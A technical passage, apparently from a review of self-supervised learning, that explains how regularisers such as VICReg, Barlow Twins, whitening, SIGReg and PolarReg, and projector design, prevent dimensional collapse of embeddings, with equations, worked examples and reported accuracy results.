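| Depth | Width, representation size and distortions | The shallower network has more directions, and its weak ones grow earlier |
| Model width | Depth, data and number of representation coordinates | The wider network keeps more directions, especially on the full dataset |
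| Amount of data | Architecture and distortions | The small network loses directions as data are added, while the large one keeps them |

To test whether a distortion caused the collapse, a probe for the property it alters is more informative than the effective rank alone. If colour jitter was the cause, removing it should improve a probe for colour much more than one for shape. If every probe improves equally, removing the jitter may have made the training task easier in some general way. The corresponding experiment in a JEPA changes how much of the input is masked.

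Depth is hard to isolate because adding layers also adds parameters and can change the best learning rate, as the warm-up result for ResNet-34 shows. Each depth therefore needs its own small search over learning rates. Changing the number of projector layers is easier than rebuilding the encoder, but the projector also protects the representation from collapse, so a test of encoder depth should keep the projector unchanged.

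It is best to vary model size and data size together by training both a small and a large network on a small and a large subset of the data. Drawing the small subset from the large one keeps the images comparable. With a fixed number of training steps, images in the small subset are repeated more often, so a second set of runs should fix the number of passes over the data instead. If the small network collapses on the large subset in both sets of runs, repetition alone does not explain the collapse.

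Distortions and depth can also act together. Suppose that weakening the distortions restores the missing directions in a deep network, while a shallow network has them either way. The strong distortions then cause collapse only when the network is deep, so either weakening them or using a shallower network would prevent it. Training all four combinations of distortion strength and depth, each with several random seeds, would reveal this. Testing weaker distortions only in the deep network would suggest that the distortions were the only cause.

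## Choosing a loss term that keeps embeddings spread out

If changing the distortions, the architecture or the learning rate does not restore the missing directions, another option is to add a loss term that penalises embeddings for being too narrowly spread. The weakest terms constrain only the variance of each coordinate. Stronger ones also constrain the correlations between coordinates, and the strictest constrain the shape of the whole distribution. All of them act on the embedding, so they affect the representation only through the projector.

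### The variance of each coordinate

VICReg's variance term is the simplest. For a batch $Z$ of $n$ embeddings with $d$ coordinates, Bardes, Ponce and LeCun (2021), in *VICReg*, define it as

$$v(Z) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\max\Big(0,\ \gamma - \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(z^j) + \epsilon}\Big),$$

where $z^j$ is the $j$-th coordinate across the batch, $\gamma = 1$ is the target standard deviation and $\epsilon = 0.0001$ prevents a division by zero in the gradient. A coordinate adds nothing to the penalty once its standard deviation reaches 1, and there is no upper limit.

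The square root makes the penalty stronger when the embeddings have little spread. If a coordinate has standard deviation $s$, the slope of its variance with respect to $s$ is $2s$, so a penalty on the variance would weaken as the embeddings shrink, which is when it is most needed. With $\epsilon = 10^{-4}$, the slope of $\sqrt{s^2+\epsilon}$ is above 0.99 at $s = 0.1$ and still 0.71 at $s = 0.01$.

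A positive weight on this term does not by itself exclude complete collapse. Lee (2026), in *Vision-Predictor-Action*, a paper on robot control, calculates the loss of an encoder with a constant output. Its prediction error is zero, so only the variance penalty remains, and with a weight $\lambda_v$ the total is

$$\lambda_v(\gamma - \sqrt{\epsilon}) .$$

With the usual weight of 25, a constant output has a total loss of 24.75. Another encoder is a better solution only if its total loss is lower, which is easier to achieve when the weight is large.

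If the weight $\lambda_v$ on the variance term is too small, the embeddings shrink, and if it is smaller still, they collapse. Suppose one coordinate has standard deviation $s$, and its values for two views of an image differ by a mean squared error of $0.5s^2$. The loss for that coordinate is then $0.5s^2 + \lambda_v\max(0, 1-\sqrt{s^2+0.0001})$. With $\lambda_v = 25$, the standard deviation that minimizes this loss is about 1, as intended. With $\lambda_v = 0.1$, it is about 0.1, and with any weight of 0.01 or less, it is exactly zero.

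### Correlations between coordinates

Variance alone is not enough even with a large weight. Take two coordinates that each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Their covariance matrix is

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalue 1.9 along the diagonal direction (1, 1) and 0.1 along (1, −1). The variance term is zero, but the effective rank is only 1.22. This is a mild version of the unit-variance embeddings of Hua and colleagues, whose coordinates correlated at 0.99.

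VICReg's covariance term penalises the off-diagonal entries:

$$c(Z) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i\neq j} C_{ij}^2 .$$

In the example it equals 0.81, and it falls to zero only when the correlation does. The full loss adds the mean squared distance between the two views, $s(Z,Z')$:

$$\ell = \lambda\, s(Z,Z') + \mu\,[v(Z)+v(Z')] + \nu\,[c(Z)+c(Z')] .$$

Bardes and colleagues set $\lambda = \mu = 25$ and $\nu = 1$. The covariance term has more influence than its small weight suggests, because it sums each coordinate's squared covariances with all the others. If all pairs correlate at 0.05, the term is $(d-1)\times 0.0025$, or about 20 for the 8,192 coordinates they use.

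Lee proves that the variance and covariance penalties can both reach zero only if the batch size $n$ is larger than the number of coordinates $d$, since a batch of $n$ embeddings spans at most $n-1$ directions. Lee's own robot model, which uses batches of 64 embeddings with 256 coordinates each, does not meet this condition. Neither does the standard VICReg recipe, which uses batches of 2,048. In that recipe, even uncorrelated coordinates with unit variance would give a covariance term of about $(d-1)/(n-1) \approx 4$ because of chance correlations within the batch.

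VICReg still trains well in this setting, probably because chance correlations change from batch to batch and their gradients largely cancel, while real correlations persist and produce a steady gradient. A covariance term that levels off above zero is therefore not by itself a sign of collapse. Computing the spectrum on embeddings pooled from many batches is a better check.

### Correlations across the two views

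Barlow Twins combines the matching of views and the decorrelation of coordinates in one matrix. Zbontar, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Barlow Twins*, centre the embeddings $z^A$ and $z^B$ of the two views over the batch and compute

$$\mathcal{C}_{ij} = \frac{\sum_b z^A_{b,i}\,z^B_{b,j}}{\sqrt{\sum_b (z^A_{b,i})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_b (z^B_{b,j})^2}},$$

where $b$ runs over the images in the batch. The loss is

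$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i (1-\mathcal{C}_{ii})^2 + \lambda\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i}\mathcal{C}_{ij}^2 .$$

Each diagonal entry measures the fraction of a coordinate's variance that the two distorted views share. If a coordinate is the sum of a shared part with variance $a$ and a part with variance $c$ that differs independently between the views, then $\mathcal{C}_{ii} = a/(a+c)$. Multiplying the coordinate by any nonzero constant leaves this ratio unchanged, so shrinking the network's output does not lower the loss, and the loss needs no separate variance term.

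Zbontar and colleagues removed parts of the loss one at a time and trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 300 epochs (passes over the data) each time.

| Version of the loss | Linear-probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full loss | 71.4% |
| Diagonal term only | 57.3% |
| Off-diagonal term only | 0.1% |
| No batch normalisation in the projector's hidden layers | 71.2% |
| The same, with covariances in place of correlations | 53.4% |

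The diagonal term alone prevents a constant output, because a constant coordinate cannot correlate with anything, but it allows coordinates to repeat one another, and accuracy falls by 14 points. The off-diagonal term alone gives chance accuracy for 1,000 classes, because nothing makes the views agree. The last two rows show that dividing by the standard deviations has a substantial effect on accuracy, while normalisation inside the projector has little effect here.

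After 1,000 epochs of training, Barlow Twins and VICReg both reach 73.2% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 69.3% for SimCLR and 74.3% for BYOL. Accuracy therefore gives little reason to choose between Barlow Twins and VICReg. VICReg is easier to use when the two branches have different architectures or kinds of input, such as images and text, because it constrains the spread of each branch's embeddings separately.

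### Whitening

Penalties leave the optimiser free to accept some correlation in exchange for a better match between views. Whitening removes that freedom by transforming the embeddings before it compares them. If the batch covariance is $C = U\Lambda U^T$, with the principal directions in $U$ and the eigenvalues in $\Lambda$, the whitened embedding is

$$\tilde z = \Lambda^{-1/2}U^T(z-\bar z) .$$

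Whitening gives the batch an identity covariance matrix whatever the network does, so the network can no longer bring a loss that only matches views to zero by producing a constant output. W-MSE (Ermolov et al., 2021) uses whitening and also places the whitened vectors on the unit sphere.

In the two-coordinate example, whitening divides the strong direction by 1.38 and the weak one by 0.32, so both count equally in the matching loss. If the weak direction carries real information, the network gets a useful gradient for it, but if it carries mostly noise, whitening amplifies that noise about threefold. The formula also requires more embeddings than coordinates, because otherwise some eigenvalues are zero and have no inverse square root.

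Zbontar and colleagues describe their loss as a soft form of whitening and report that it outperforms exact whitening. A soft penalty also works with 8,192 coordinates and batches of 256, where exact whitening would be impossible.

### What a flat spectrum leaves open

Barlow Twins, VICReg and whitening constrain only means, variances and correlations, so they can leave coordinates that are uncorrelated but still depend on each other. For example, if $x$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution and a fair coin toss sets $y$ to $x$ or $-x$, the points lie on two crossing lines. Each coordinate has variance 1, their correlation is zero, and the effective rank is 2, yet $x$ determines $y$ up to its sign. *Beyond Pairwise Correlations* (2024) raises this problem for Barlow Twins and seeks to reduce redundancy beyond pairwise correlation.

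The table compares four distributions of two coordinates. Its last column shows whether the projection onto every line through the origin follows a standard normal distribution.

| Distribution | VICReg variance term | VICReg covariance term | Normal along every line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant output | 0.99 | 0 | No |
| Unit variances, correlation 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 | No |
| X shape | 0 | 0 | No |
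| Standard Gaussian | 0 | 0 | Yes |

Information theory gives another description of the same gap. Shwartz-Ziv, Balestriero and colleagues (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Variance-Invariance-Covariance Regularization*, connect VICReg's loss to maximising the information that embeddings carry. Arnez and Gomez-Villa (2026), in *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy*, point out that VICReg does this through an upper bound on the entropy $h(Z)$ of the embeddings. Up to a shared constant,

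$$h(Z)\ \le\ \tfrac12\ln\det C\ \le\ \tfrac12\sum_j \ln C_{jj} .$$

With a correlation of 0.9, the expression on the right is 0 and the one in the middle is −0.83. Removing the correlation closes the second gap, but the first gap remains unless the distribution is Gaussian. Raising an upper bound therefore does not guarantee that the entropy rises. In the X-shaped example, both bounds have the same value as for a round Gaussian cloud, but the entropy is minus infinity because the points fill no area.

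Two alternatives follow from this analysis. LogDet maximises the middle expression directly, which strongly penalises any eigenvalue close to zero. PairDist uses the distances between pairs of embeddings to estimate a lower bound on entropy, so increasing this estimate does guarantee some entropy. Arnez and Gomez-Villa compare these losses only in theory. *Radial-VCReg* (2026) keeps VICReg's terms and adds one that brings the lengths of the embeddings closer to those of Gaussian vectors.

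### How SIGReg tests the whole distribution

LeJEPA's regulariser, SIGReg, compares the whole distribution of embeddings with a standard Gaussian. It avoids a direct comparison in high dimensions, which would be expensive, by running many one-dimensional ones. For each batch, the calculation has four steps:

1. Draw random unit vectors $a$, called slices. Balestriero and LeCun recommend 1,024 of them, drawn afresh at every training step.
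2. Project every embedding $z_n$ onto each slice, which gives a list of $N$ numbers $a^Tz_n$ per slice.
3. Compare each list with a standard normal distribution.
4. Average the results over the slices.

The comparison in the third step uses the characteristic function, which is the average of $e^{itx}$ over a distribution, taken for every frequency $t$. It determines the distribution completely. For a standard normal variable it is $e^{-t^2/2}$, and for the projected batch it is

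$$\hat\varphi_a(t) = \frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N} e^{it\,a^Tz_n} .$$

The Epps–Pulley statistic, a test for normality from 1983, adds up the squared differences:

$$T(a) = N\int \big|\hat\varphi_a(t)-e^{-t^2/2}\big|^2\,w(t)\,dt ,$$

where $w$ is a bell-shaped weight that reduces the influence of high frequencies. In practice, 17 values of $t$ between −5 and 5 are enough to approximate the integral.

In the X-shaped example, projecting onto either coordinate axis gives an exactly normal distribution. Projecting onto the diagonal gives zero for half the points and a normal variable with variance 2 for the rest. The characteristic function of this projection is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12e^{-t^2}$, which equals 0.51 at $t=2$, while the target is 0.14. The statistic for that slice is therefore large, and its gradient moves the points off the two lines. Balestriero and LeCun put such an X in two of 512 coordinates,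 and gradient descent with 16 new slices per step unfolded it.

Matching every projection determines the joint distribution. The characteristic function of a vector $z$ at the point $ta$ is $\mathbb{E}\,e^{i(ta)^Tz}$, which is also the characteristic function of the projection $a^Tz$ at $t$. Every point in the space has the form $ta$ for some direction $a$ and number $t$. If all the projections are standard normal, the joint characteristic function is therefore $e^{-\|u\|^2/2}$ at every point $u$, and only the isotropic Gaussian has that characteristic function. This result is a form of the Cramér–Wold theorem and requires all directions, whereas training uses a finite number.

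Balestriero and LeCun also considered simpler tests. Matching the first few moments, such as the variance and skewness, does not determine a distribution, and the gradients of higher moments can explode. Tests that sort the projections are hard to run across several processors. The Epps–Pulley statistic has a bounded gradient and requires only averages. Replacing it with a check that each projection has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 recovers VICReg in the limit of many slices, because unit variance in every direction, not just along each coordinate, forces the correlations to zero.

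The complete LeJEPA loss is

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \lambda\,\text{SIGReg},$$

where the prediction loss pulls each view of an image towards the average of its large crops. The default $\lambda$ is 0.05. The method needs no stop-gradient, teacher or predictor to prevent collapse.

### The case for an isotropic Gaussian

The argument for this target begins with a linear probe. If a probe fits $N$ labels with noise variance $\sigma^2$ by least squares, the variance of its learned weight along a principal direction with eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ is about $\sigma^2/(N\lambda_k)$. The total is

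$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\sum_k\frac{1}{\lambda_k},$$

and for a fixed sum of eigenvalues it is smallest when they are all equal. With eigenvalues 1.9 and 0.1 the sum is 10.5, compared with 2 for two eigenvalues of 1. Balestriero and LeCun also prove that a probe with a penalty on large weights has a larger bias on at least one task when the eigenvalues differ. For nearest-neighbour and kernel probes, they show under smoothness assumptions that the isotropic Gaussian is the unique distribution that minimises a measure of bias.

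Both results are limited. The first concerns the probe's weights, not its predictions. An error in the weight along direction $k$ changes the predictions in proportion to $\lambda_k$, which cancels the $1/\lambda_k$, so the expected error of an unpenalised probe on new data from the same distribution is about $2\sigma^2/N$ in both cases. The second shows that some task suffers, but other tasks can gain, as in the ridge-regression example from *Isotropic Yet Undecodable*. An isotropic target is sensible for someone who knows nothing about later tasks, but Das and Chaudhari object that natural tasks have structure that uneven embeddings can suit.

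### Reported results and cost

Balestriero and LeCun used LeJEPA to train about 50 architectures from eight families on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and all reached between 91.5% and 95% accuracy with a linear probe. On the full ImageNet, the largest vision transformer in their main result, a ViT-H/14, reached 79%. On about 11,000 galaxy images, encoders trained from scratch with LeJEPA outperformed DINOv2 and DINOv3, two large models trained on natural photographs.

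The comparison with I-JEPA is closer. With all labels available, a LeJEPA model with 304 million parameters, trained for 100 epochs, averaged 79.5% over eight datasets, while an I-JEPA model with 632 million parameters, trained for 300 epochs, averaged 78.5%. With one labelled example per class, I-JEPA was slightly ahead, at 30.2% compared with 29.6%. An improved version of I-JEPA beat this LeJEPA model in both settings. LeJEPA's advantage here is mainly its smaller model and shorter training.

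Balestriero and LeCun also report that the training loss predicts accuracy, with a rank correlation across runs of about 0.85, or nearly 0.99 after a correction for $\lambda$. This would let researchers choose hyperparameters without labels. But in Kakati's particle-detector runs, a simplified LeJEPA loss kept falling while a probe recovered less and less, which is a reason for caution. Both findings can be true, because the correlation compares different runs, whereas Kakati followed single runs over time.

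SIGReg's compute and memory use grows linearly with the batch size, while Barlow Twins and VICReg need a matrix whose size grows with the square of the number of coordinates (67 million entries for 8,192 coordinates). SIGReg can still use a lot of memory, because the program stores a value for every combination of embedding, slice and frequency. Das and Chaudhari measured a peak of 34 GB for a batch of 2,048 with 4,096 slices. The recommended 1,024 slices should need roughly a quarter of that.

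### Collapsed batches that pass the test

Das and Chaudhari tested how well SIGReg detects dimensional collapse. They confined batches of 256 embeddings to a random subspace of a 64-dimensional space and adjusted the embeddings within it to minimise SIGReg. Batches that used only 48 of the 64 dimensions scored better than any sample from an isotropic Gaussian. Of the batches that used only 32 dimensions, 90% still passed the test. In a 256-dimensional space, a batch passed even though three quarters of its dimensions had collapsed.

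The failure comes from how random slices mix directions. Suppose that the embeddings use $r$ of $d$ dimensions, with variance $d/r$ in each, so the total variance is the same as for the target. On average, a random slice has a share $r/d$ of its squared length inside the subspace, so the variance along it averages exactly 1. Across slices, this variance fluctuates only slightly, with a variance of its own of

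$$\frac{2(d-r)}{r(d+2)} .$$

For $r=48$ and $d=64$, the signal is 0.010. Estimating a variance from $N$ samples adds noise of about $2/N$, which is 0.008 for a batch of 256, so the signal barely exceeds the noise. Neither expression depends on the number of slices, which is why more slices do not help. With a batch of 1,024, the noise falls to 0.002, and the test did reject the batches with 48 dimensions.

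These batches are adversarial, since Das and Chaudhari optimised them to pass. Training uses new images at every step, and the expected penalty remains somewhat higher for collapsed embeddings, so SIGReg still discourages collapse. But when Das and Chaudhari measured real LeJEPA encoders, the participation ratio of the embeddings stayed far below the number of dimensions throughout training. This also weakens the argument that SIGReg closes the entropy gap, because Arnez and Gomez-Villa prove that only for embeddings that have reached the Gaussian target.

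### A conflict with matching the views

The second criticism would apply even if SIGReg worked perfectly. Write each embedding as a length $\rho_i$ times a direction. If all views of image $i$ have the same length, the part of the loss that pulls them together is proportional to

$$\sum_i \rho_i^2 D_i ,$$

where $D_i$ measures how much the directions of the views disagree. Take two images with disagreements of 0.1 and 0.4, and let one embedding have length 1 and the other length 2. Giving the greater length to the first image makes the sum $4(0.1)+1(0.4)=0.8$, while the opposite assignment makes it 1.7. The matching loss therefore favours short embeddings for images whose views disagree, such as pictures of small or partly hidden objects.

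The embeddings of those images also tend to lie in directions between the centres of two classes. An embedding's length then depends on its direction, whereas the two are independent in an isotropic Gaussian. Das and Chaudhari found this dependence in encoders trained with SIGReg, where embeddings further from the centre of their class were shorter.

They propose constraining lengths and directions separately. For $d$ coordinates, the length of a standard Gaussian vector follows the chi distribution, which concentrates around $\sqrt d$. One penalty sorts the lengths in the batch and compares them with the quantiles $q_r$ of that distribution. The other does the same for the inner products between the mean directions of different images, using the distribution that uniformly spread directions would have. Each has the form

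$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{r=1}^{m}\big(x_{(r)}-q_r\big)^2 ,$$

where $x_{(r)}$ is the $r$-th smallest of the $m$ measured values.

The inner products detect missing dimensions far better than the slices do. For uniform directions in 64 dimensions, the average squared inner product is 1/64, or 0.0156. For a batch of 256 embeddings confined to 48 dimensions, the average is at least 0.0170, and the difference is about eleven times the sampling noise.

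Das and Chaudhari then tested whether independence between length and direction helps. They used a ViT-B, a mid-sized vision transformer, on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The accuracies in the first three rows are averages over three seeds.

| Regulariser | Linear-probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| SIGReg | 78.9% |
| Length, direction and independence | 80.0% |
| Length and direction | 81.0% |
| PolarReg | 82.4% |

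Dropping the independence penalty raised the score by a point, which supports the second criticism more directly than the comparison with SIGReg does. The final version, PolarReg, turns the two penalties into a target vector for each embedding and moves the embedding towards it, so the step sizes don't have to be adjusted when the batch size or dimension changes.

On the full ImageNet, the main comparison uses a larger transformer, ViT-L, and includes VISReg, a LeJEPA variant that also relies on random projections.

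| Method | 100 epochs | 400 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| LeJEPA | 75.6% | Not reported |
| VISReg | 75.6% | 77.0% |
| PolarReg | 77.2% | 78.8% |

PolarReg matched VISReg's final accuracy in 86 epochs, 4.7 times fewer than VISReg needed, and finished 1.8 points higher. Das and Chaudhari describe the speed-up as relative to "LeJEPA and its variants", but they report LeJEPA itself only at 100 epochs, where PolarReg leads it by 1.6 points. Methods with more elaborate safeguards against collapse remain ahead on the smaller model, ViT-B. After 400 epochs, it reached 76.7% with PolarReg, 78.2% with DINO and 79.8% with iBOT, a method related to DINO that also predicts masked patches.

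PolarReg also ran 35 to 164 times faster than SIGReg, and it used 0.14 GB of memory in the test where SIGReg used 34 GB. These figures cover only the regulariser. The encoder usually takes most of the time in a training step, so the whole step speeds up by less.

PolarReg's target has an almost flat spectrum, so the claim in the critique's title that LeJEPA's features should not be isotropic is not a recommendation for steep spectra. If embedding lengths follow the chi distribution and directions are uniform, every eigenvalue lies within $2/\sqrt d$ of 1, however the lengths depend on the directions. For 256 coordinates, the eigenvalues lie between about 0.88 and 1.13. Unlike the Gaussian, PolarReg's target allows unclear images to have shorter embeddings.

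### A full spectrum without information

A well-spread distribution does not guarantee that the embeddings carry useful information. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* proves this for models that predict the vector $z$ of a hidden part of the input from its visible context $x$. The covariance of $z$ splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(z) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}(z\mid x)\big] + \mathrm{Cov}\big(\mathbb{E}[z\mid x]\big) .$$

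Variation in the embeddings is the sum of a part that the context cannot predict and a part that it can. SIGReg, VICReg and whitening constrain only this sum.

Suppose each coordinate has variance 1 and all variables are jointly Gaussian. If the context explains 0.9 of that variance, it provides $\tfrac12\ln(1/0.1)$, or about 1.15 nats, of information about the coordinate (a nat is about 1.44 bits). If the context explains 0.01, it provides 0.005 nats. In both cases the covariance spectrum is flat, the effective rank is at its maximum, and SIGReg is at its minimum. As the explained share goes to zero, $z$ becomes an isotropic Gaussian independent of its context. With a deterministic encoder, the unexplained part could be any code for the hidden input that the context does not reveal, rather than random noise.

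The prediction loss partly prevents this. With the total variance fixed, the prediction error falls only if the context explains a larger share of that variance. The useless solution therefore has a high prediction loss, and training should move away from it when the data allow a better one. Text often does not allow one, because many different words can fill the same gap. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* predicts, without running the experiment, that adding SIGReg to its text model would keep the effective rank high but leave performance on later tasks poor.

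An encoder can have a flat spectrum and a low prediction loss while ignoring important parts of its input. In *Self-Supervised Pretraining of Molecular Graph Encoders with LeJEPA*, Kulczykowski and Łabędzki (2026) gave their encoder 217 chemical descriptors of each molecule alongside its structure. If every view included the descriptors, the encoder could match the views by copying them and ignore the structure. Because the descriptors differ between molecules, the embeddings could still be spread out. To prevent this shortcut, Kulczykowski and Łabędzki attached the descriptors only to views of the whole molecule and trained the encoder to predict those views from fragments without descriptors.

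Their results also show that the benefit of spread for predicting activity against HIV levelled off at about 16 to 32 effective dimensions, although the embedding had 128 coordinates. Frozen embeddings from the trained network scored 0.788, compared with 0.665 for an untrained network, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Training therefore produced useful information, but that information didn't fill the available space.

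### Practical settings

**Batch size.** None of these losses requires the very large batches that contrastive methods often use. Barlow Twins lost almost no accuracy with batches of 256, while SimCLR lost about 4 points, although Zbontar and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each batch size. LeJEPA with a ViT-L reached 72.2% accuracy with batches of 128, 74.2% with 256, 74.7% with 512 and 74.1% with 1,024. Larger batches make SIGReg more sensitive to missing dimensions, but accuracy improved little beyond 256. A batch size of 256 or 512 is a reasonable starting point.

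**Number of coordinates.** Barlow Twins and VICReg do best with embeddings much wider than the representation, and both use 8,192 coordinates with a 2,048-dimensional ResNet-50 representation. LeJEPA tends to do better with narrower embeddings. With 1,024 slices and a 512-dimensional representation, 64 coordinates gave 75.3% and 1,024 gave 73.7%. This agrees with Das and Chaudhari's analysis, in which SIGReg becomes less sensitive as the dimension grows. Changing the loss therefore requires a new search over projector widths.

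**Loss weight.** Published starting points are 0.005 for the off-diagonal term of Barlow Twins, 25, 25 and 1 for VICReg, and 0.05 for LeJEPA. These weights carry over only if each loss term is scaled the same way. For example, LeJEPA's published formula for the prediction loss sums squared differences over coordinates, but its code averages them, which changes the balance between the terms by a factor of 128 when there are 128 coordinates. The code also multiplies SIGReg by the batch size, so doubling the batch doubles the penalty for the same departure from the target. Kulczykowski and Łabędzki use a weight of 0.2, but their formula omits the batch-size factor, so their weight may not be comparable with 0.05.

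Balestriero and LeCun describe accuracy as stable across loss weights, but Das and Chaudhari find in the same published results that accuracy on the 100-class subset varies by up to 7.7 points with the weight. A short search over three or four values, spaced by factors of about three, takes little compute compared with a full run at a poor setting. The spreading term is probably too weak if the effective rank or the scale of the embeddings falls early in training, and probably too strong if the spectrum is flat but the views hardly agree.

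**Learning-rate warm-up.** Barlow Twins and VICReg use a ten-epoch warm-up, and LeJEPA's standard recipe also includes one. Kulczykowski and Łabędzki left it out because, in their experience, the prediction term could collapse the model before SIGReg took effect. They don't report a comparison with and without warm-up, and their explanation isn't obvious, since a lower learning rate slows both terms equally. In *The JEPA Paradox in Language*, a longer warm-up delayed collapse in a text model that had no spreading term.

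The spreading term should have its full weight from the first step, because increasing the weight gradually would give the prediction term more influence early in training. To test whether the learning rate needs a warm-up on a new kind of data, one can run the first few thousand steps with and without it, recording the effective rank and average standard deviation of the embeddings every hundred steps. If both measures drop sharply only in the run with the warm-up, the warm-up should be shortened or removed.

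## Choosing the projector, the predictor and weight penalties

Changing the network or constraining its weights can also protect the representation, without changing the main loss. In contrastive training, the projector makes by far the largest difference, and weight penalties add little. BYOL and SimSiam also need a predictor and a stop-gradient, which prevent a constant output but do not guarantee that the representation keeps variance in every direction.

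### Why the projector collapses and the encoder is spared

*Investigating the Benefits of Projection Head for Representation Learning* (Xue, Gan and colleagues, 2024) shows the basic effect in a model with two linear layers, the first serving as the encoder and the second as the projector. In the smallest-weight solution of a contrastive loss, the two layers have equal singular values and matching directions, much like the aligned layers in the analysis by Jing and colleagues. If the encoder multiplies a feature by $\gamma$, the projector multiplies it by $\gamma$ again, so the embedding contains it with weight $\gamma^2$.

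Suppose two input features have variance 1 and weights $\gamma$ of 1 and 0.5. The representation then has variances 1 and 0.25 and an effective rank of 1.65, while the embedding has variances 1 and 0.0625 and an effective rank of 1.25. Without a projector, the loss would act directly on the encoder's output, which would then have the steeper spectrum.

In this linear model, both layers keep the same features and differ only in how unequally they weight them. Xue and colleagues show that with nonlinear layers, the encoder can also keep features that are absent from the embedding.

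Trained networks show the same pattern. *On the Role of the Projector in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* compares SimCLR encoders trained with and without a projector on three image datasets. Without a projector, the eigenvalue spectrum of the last encoder block dropped sharply, while that of the block before it hardly changed. When the encoder had a projector, the small eigenvalues appeared in the projector's last layer. In both cases, the layer next to the loss loses directions, and the last block of an encoder without a projector in effect serves as its projector.

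The directions that a projector discards can be useful. Gupta, Ajanthan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving the Role of Projection Head in Self-Supervised Learning*, split each representation $h$ into a part that a linear projector $A$ passes on and a part that it maps to zero:

$$h_{\text{null}} = h - A^T(AA^T)^{-1}Ah .$$

The discarded part has no direct influence on the loss, but a linear probe on it beat a probe on the embedding on every dataset except ImageNet, where it was still far better than chance. The comparison favours the discarded part in the SimCLR models, where it had up to 1,920 dimensions and the embedding had only 128.

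### Removing the projector from SimCLR

Jing and colleagues measured how much each property of the projector contributes. They trained a ResNet-50 with SimCLR on ImageNet for 100 epochs and fitted a linear probe to the representation.

| Projector | Linear-probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 51.5% |
| Linear, orthogonal | 52.2% |
| Linear, diagonal | 60.2% |
| Linear, unrestricted | 61.1% |
| Linear, fixed and low-rank | 62.3% |
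| None, loss on a fixed slice (DirectCLR) | 62.7% |
| Two layers, nonlinear | 66.5% |

The orthogonal projector barely helps because a rotation $Q$ leaves every inner product unchanged, $(Qr_i)^T(Qr_j) = r_i^Tr_j$, so the loss is the same as without a projector. A diagonal projector does nearly as well as an unrestricted projector because the encoder's last layer can learn any rotation needed. Jing and colleagues also expected a low-rank projector to be enough, since their theory of aligned layers predicts that training makes the projector low-rank.

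DirectCLR takes both simplifications to their limit by applying the contrastive loss only to the first $d_0$ coordinates of the representation, rescaled to unit length. This is equivalent to a fixed diagonal projector with ones for those coordinates and zeros elsewhere. A very small $d_0$ provides too little gradient, and setting $d_0$ to the full 2,048 is the same as having no projector.

The ignored coordinates still carry useful features because of the skip connection around the encoder's last block. Leaving out the final activation, the representation is $r = h + g(h)$, where $h$ is the block's input and $g$ is the block. The loss sends a gradient only into the first $d_0$ coordinates of $r$, but backpropagation through $g$ spreads it to all coordinates of $h$. The skip connection then carries the trained features in $h$ forward to every coordinate of $r$. A probe on the first $d_0$ coordinates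 alone reached 47.9%, so the remaining coordinates account for almost 15 points. Choosing a new random set of coordinates at every step gave only 43.0%.

*On the Role of the Projector in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* instead attributes the spread in the ignored coordinates to weights that keep their random starting values. The two descriptions are compatible because the weights in $g$ that write to those coordinates get no gradient from the loss, while the features arriving through the skip connection come from trained layers.

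Jing and colleagues say that their theory does not fully explain why a nonlinear projector prevents collapse. DirectCLR leaves this question open because the encoder's last block acts as its nonlinear projector. It also scores 3.8 points lower than an ordinary two-layer projector. Gupta and colleagues found a similar gap on CIFAR-100, where linear-probe accuracy was 54.8% without a projector, 63.3% with a random one, 65.2% with DirectCLR and 68.0% with SimCLR's usual projector.

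### The projector as a preconditioner

Chaudhry (2026), in *The Geometry of Projection Heads*, addresses the nonlinear case by treating the projector as a preconditioner, a mapping that changes how strongly the loss curves along each direction of the representation. For a linear projector $W$, the inner product of two embeddings is $z_i^T(W^TW)z_j$, where $z_i$ and $z_j$ are representations. Training $W$ therefore adjusts how much each direction counts. For a general projector $h$, the curvature of the loss $L$ at a representation $z$ is

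$$H(z) = J^T(\nabla_h^2 L)J + \sum_k \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_k}\nabla_z^2 h_k(z) ,$$

where $J$ contains the first derivatives of $h$. For a squared-error loss, the first term has no negative eigenvalues. The second term depends on the curvature of the projector itself. It vanishes for a linear projector, and almost everywhere for one with ReLU activations. With smooth activations such as Swish or GELU, it can have negative eigenvalues, and a small movement along such a direction then tends to grow.

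For example, suppose that every input has the representation (0, 0) and that the loss is $\tfrac12(h-1)^2$. With the linear projector $h = z_1$, changing $z_2$ leaves the loss at 0.5. With the curved projector $h = z_1 + \tfrac12z_2^2$, moving $z_2$ to 0.5 or −0.5 lowers the loss to 0.38, so the collapsed point is unstable.

Chaudhry proves that smooth projectors generally have this effect if the gradient at the collapsed point is not zero and the projector adapts faster than the encoder. The second condition often fails in practice because many projectors use batch normalisation, which standardises each coordinate over the batch. The projector's relative updates were about as large as the encoder's with batch normalisation, but 56 to 2,544 times as large without it at the standard learning rate.

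The proof also concerns complete collapse, although Chaudhry calls it dimensional collapse. Representations that move away from a single point can still end up in a low-dimensional subspace, because the curvature alone does not make different inputs move in different directions.

To test the theory, Chaudhry started a SimSiam-style ResNet-18 close to a constant output. With Swish, a smooth activation, the representations regained their spread at every learning rate tried, with or without batch normalisation. They stayed collapsed with ReLU when the learning rate was small and there was no batch normalisation. In a small vision transformer, the representations stayed collapsed with every projector over 20 epochs, so a smooth activation alone is not enough to guard against collapse.

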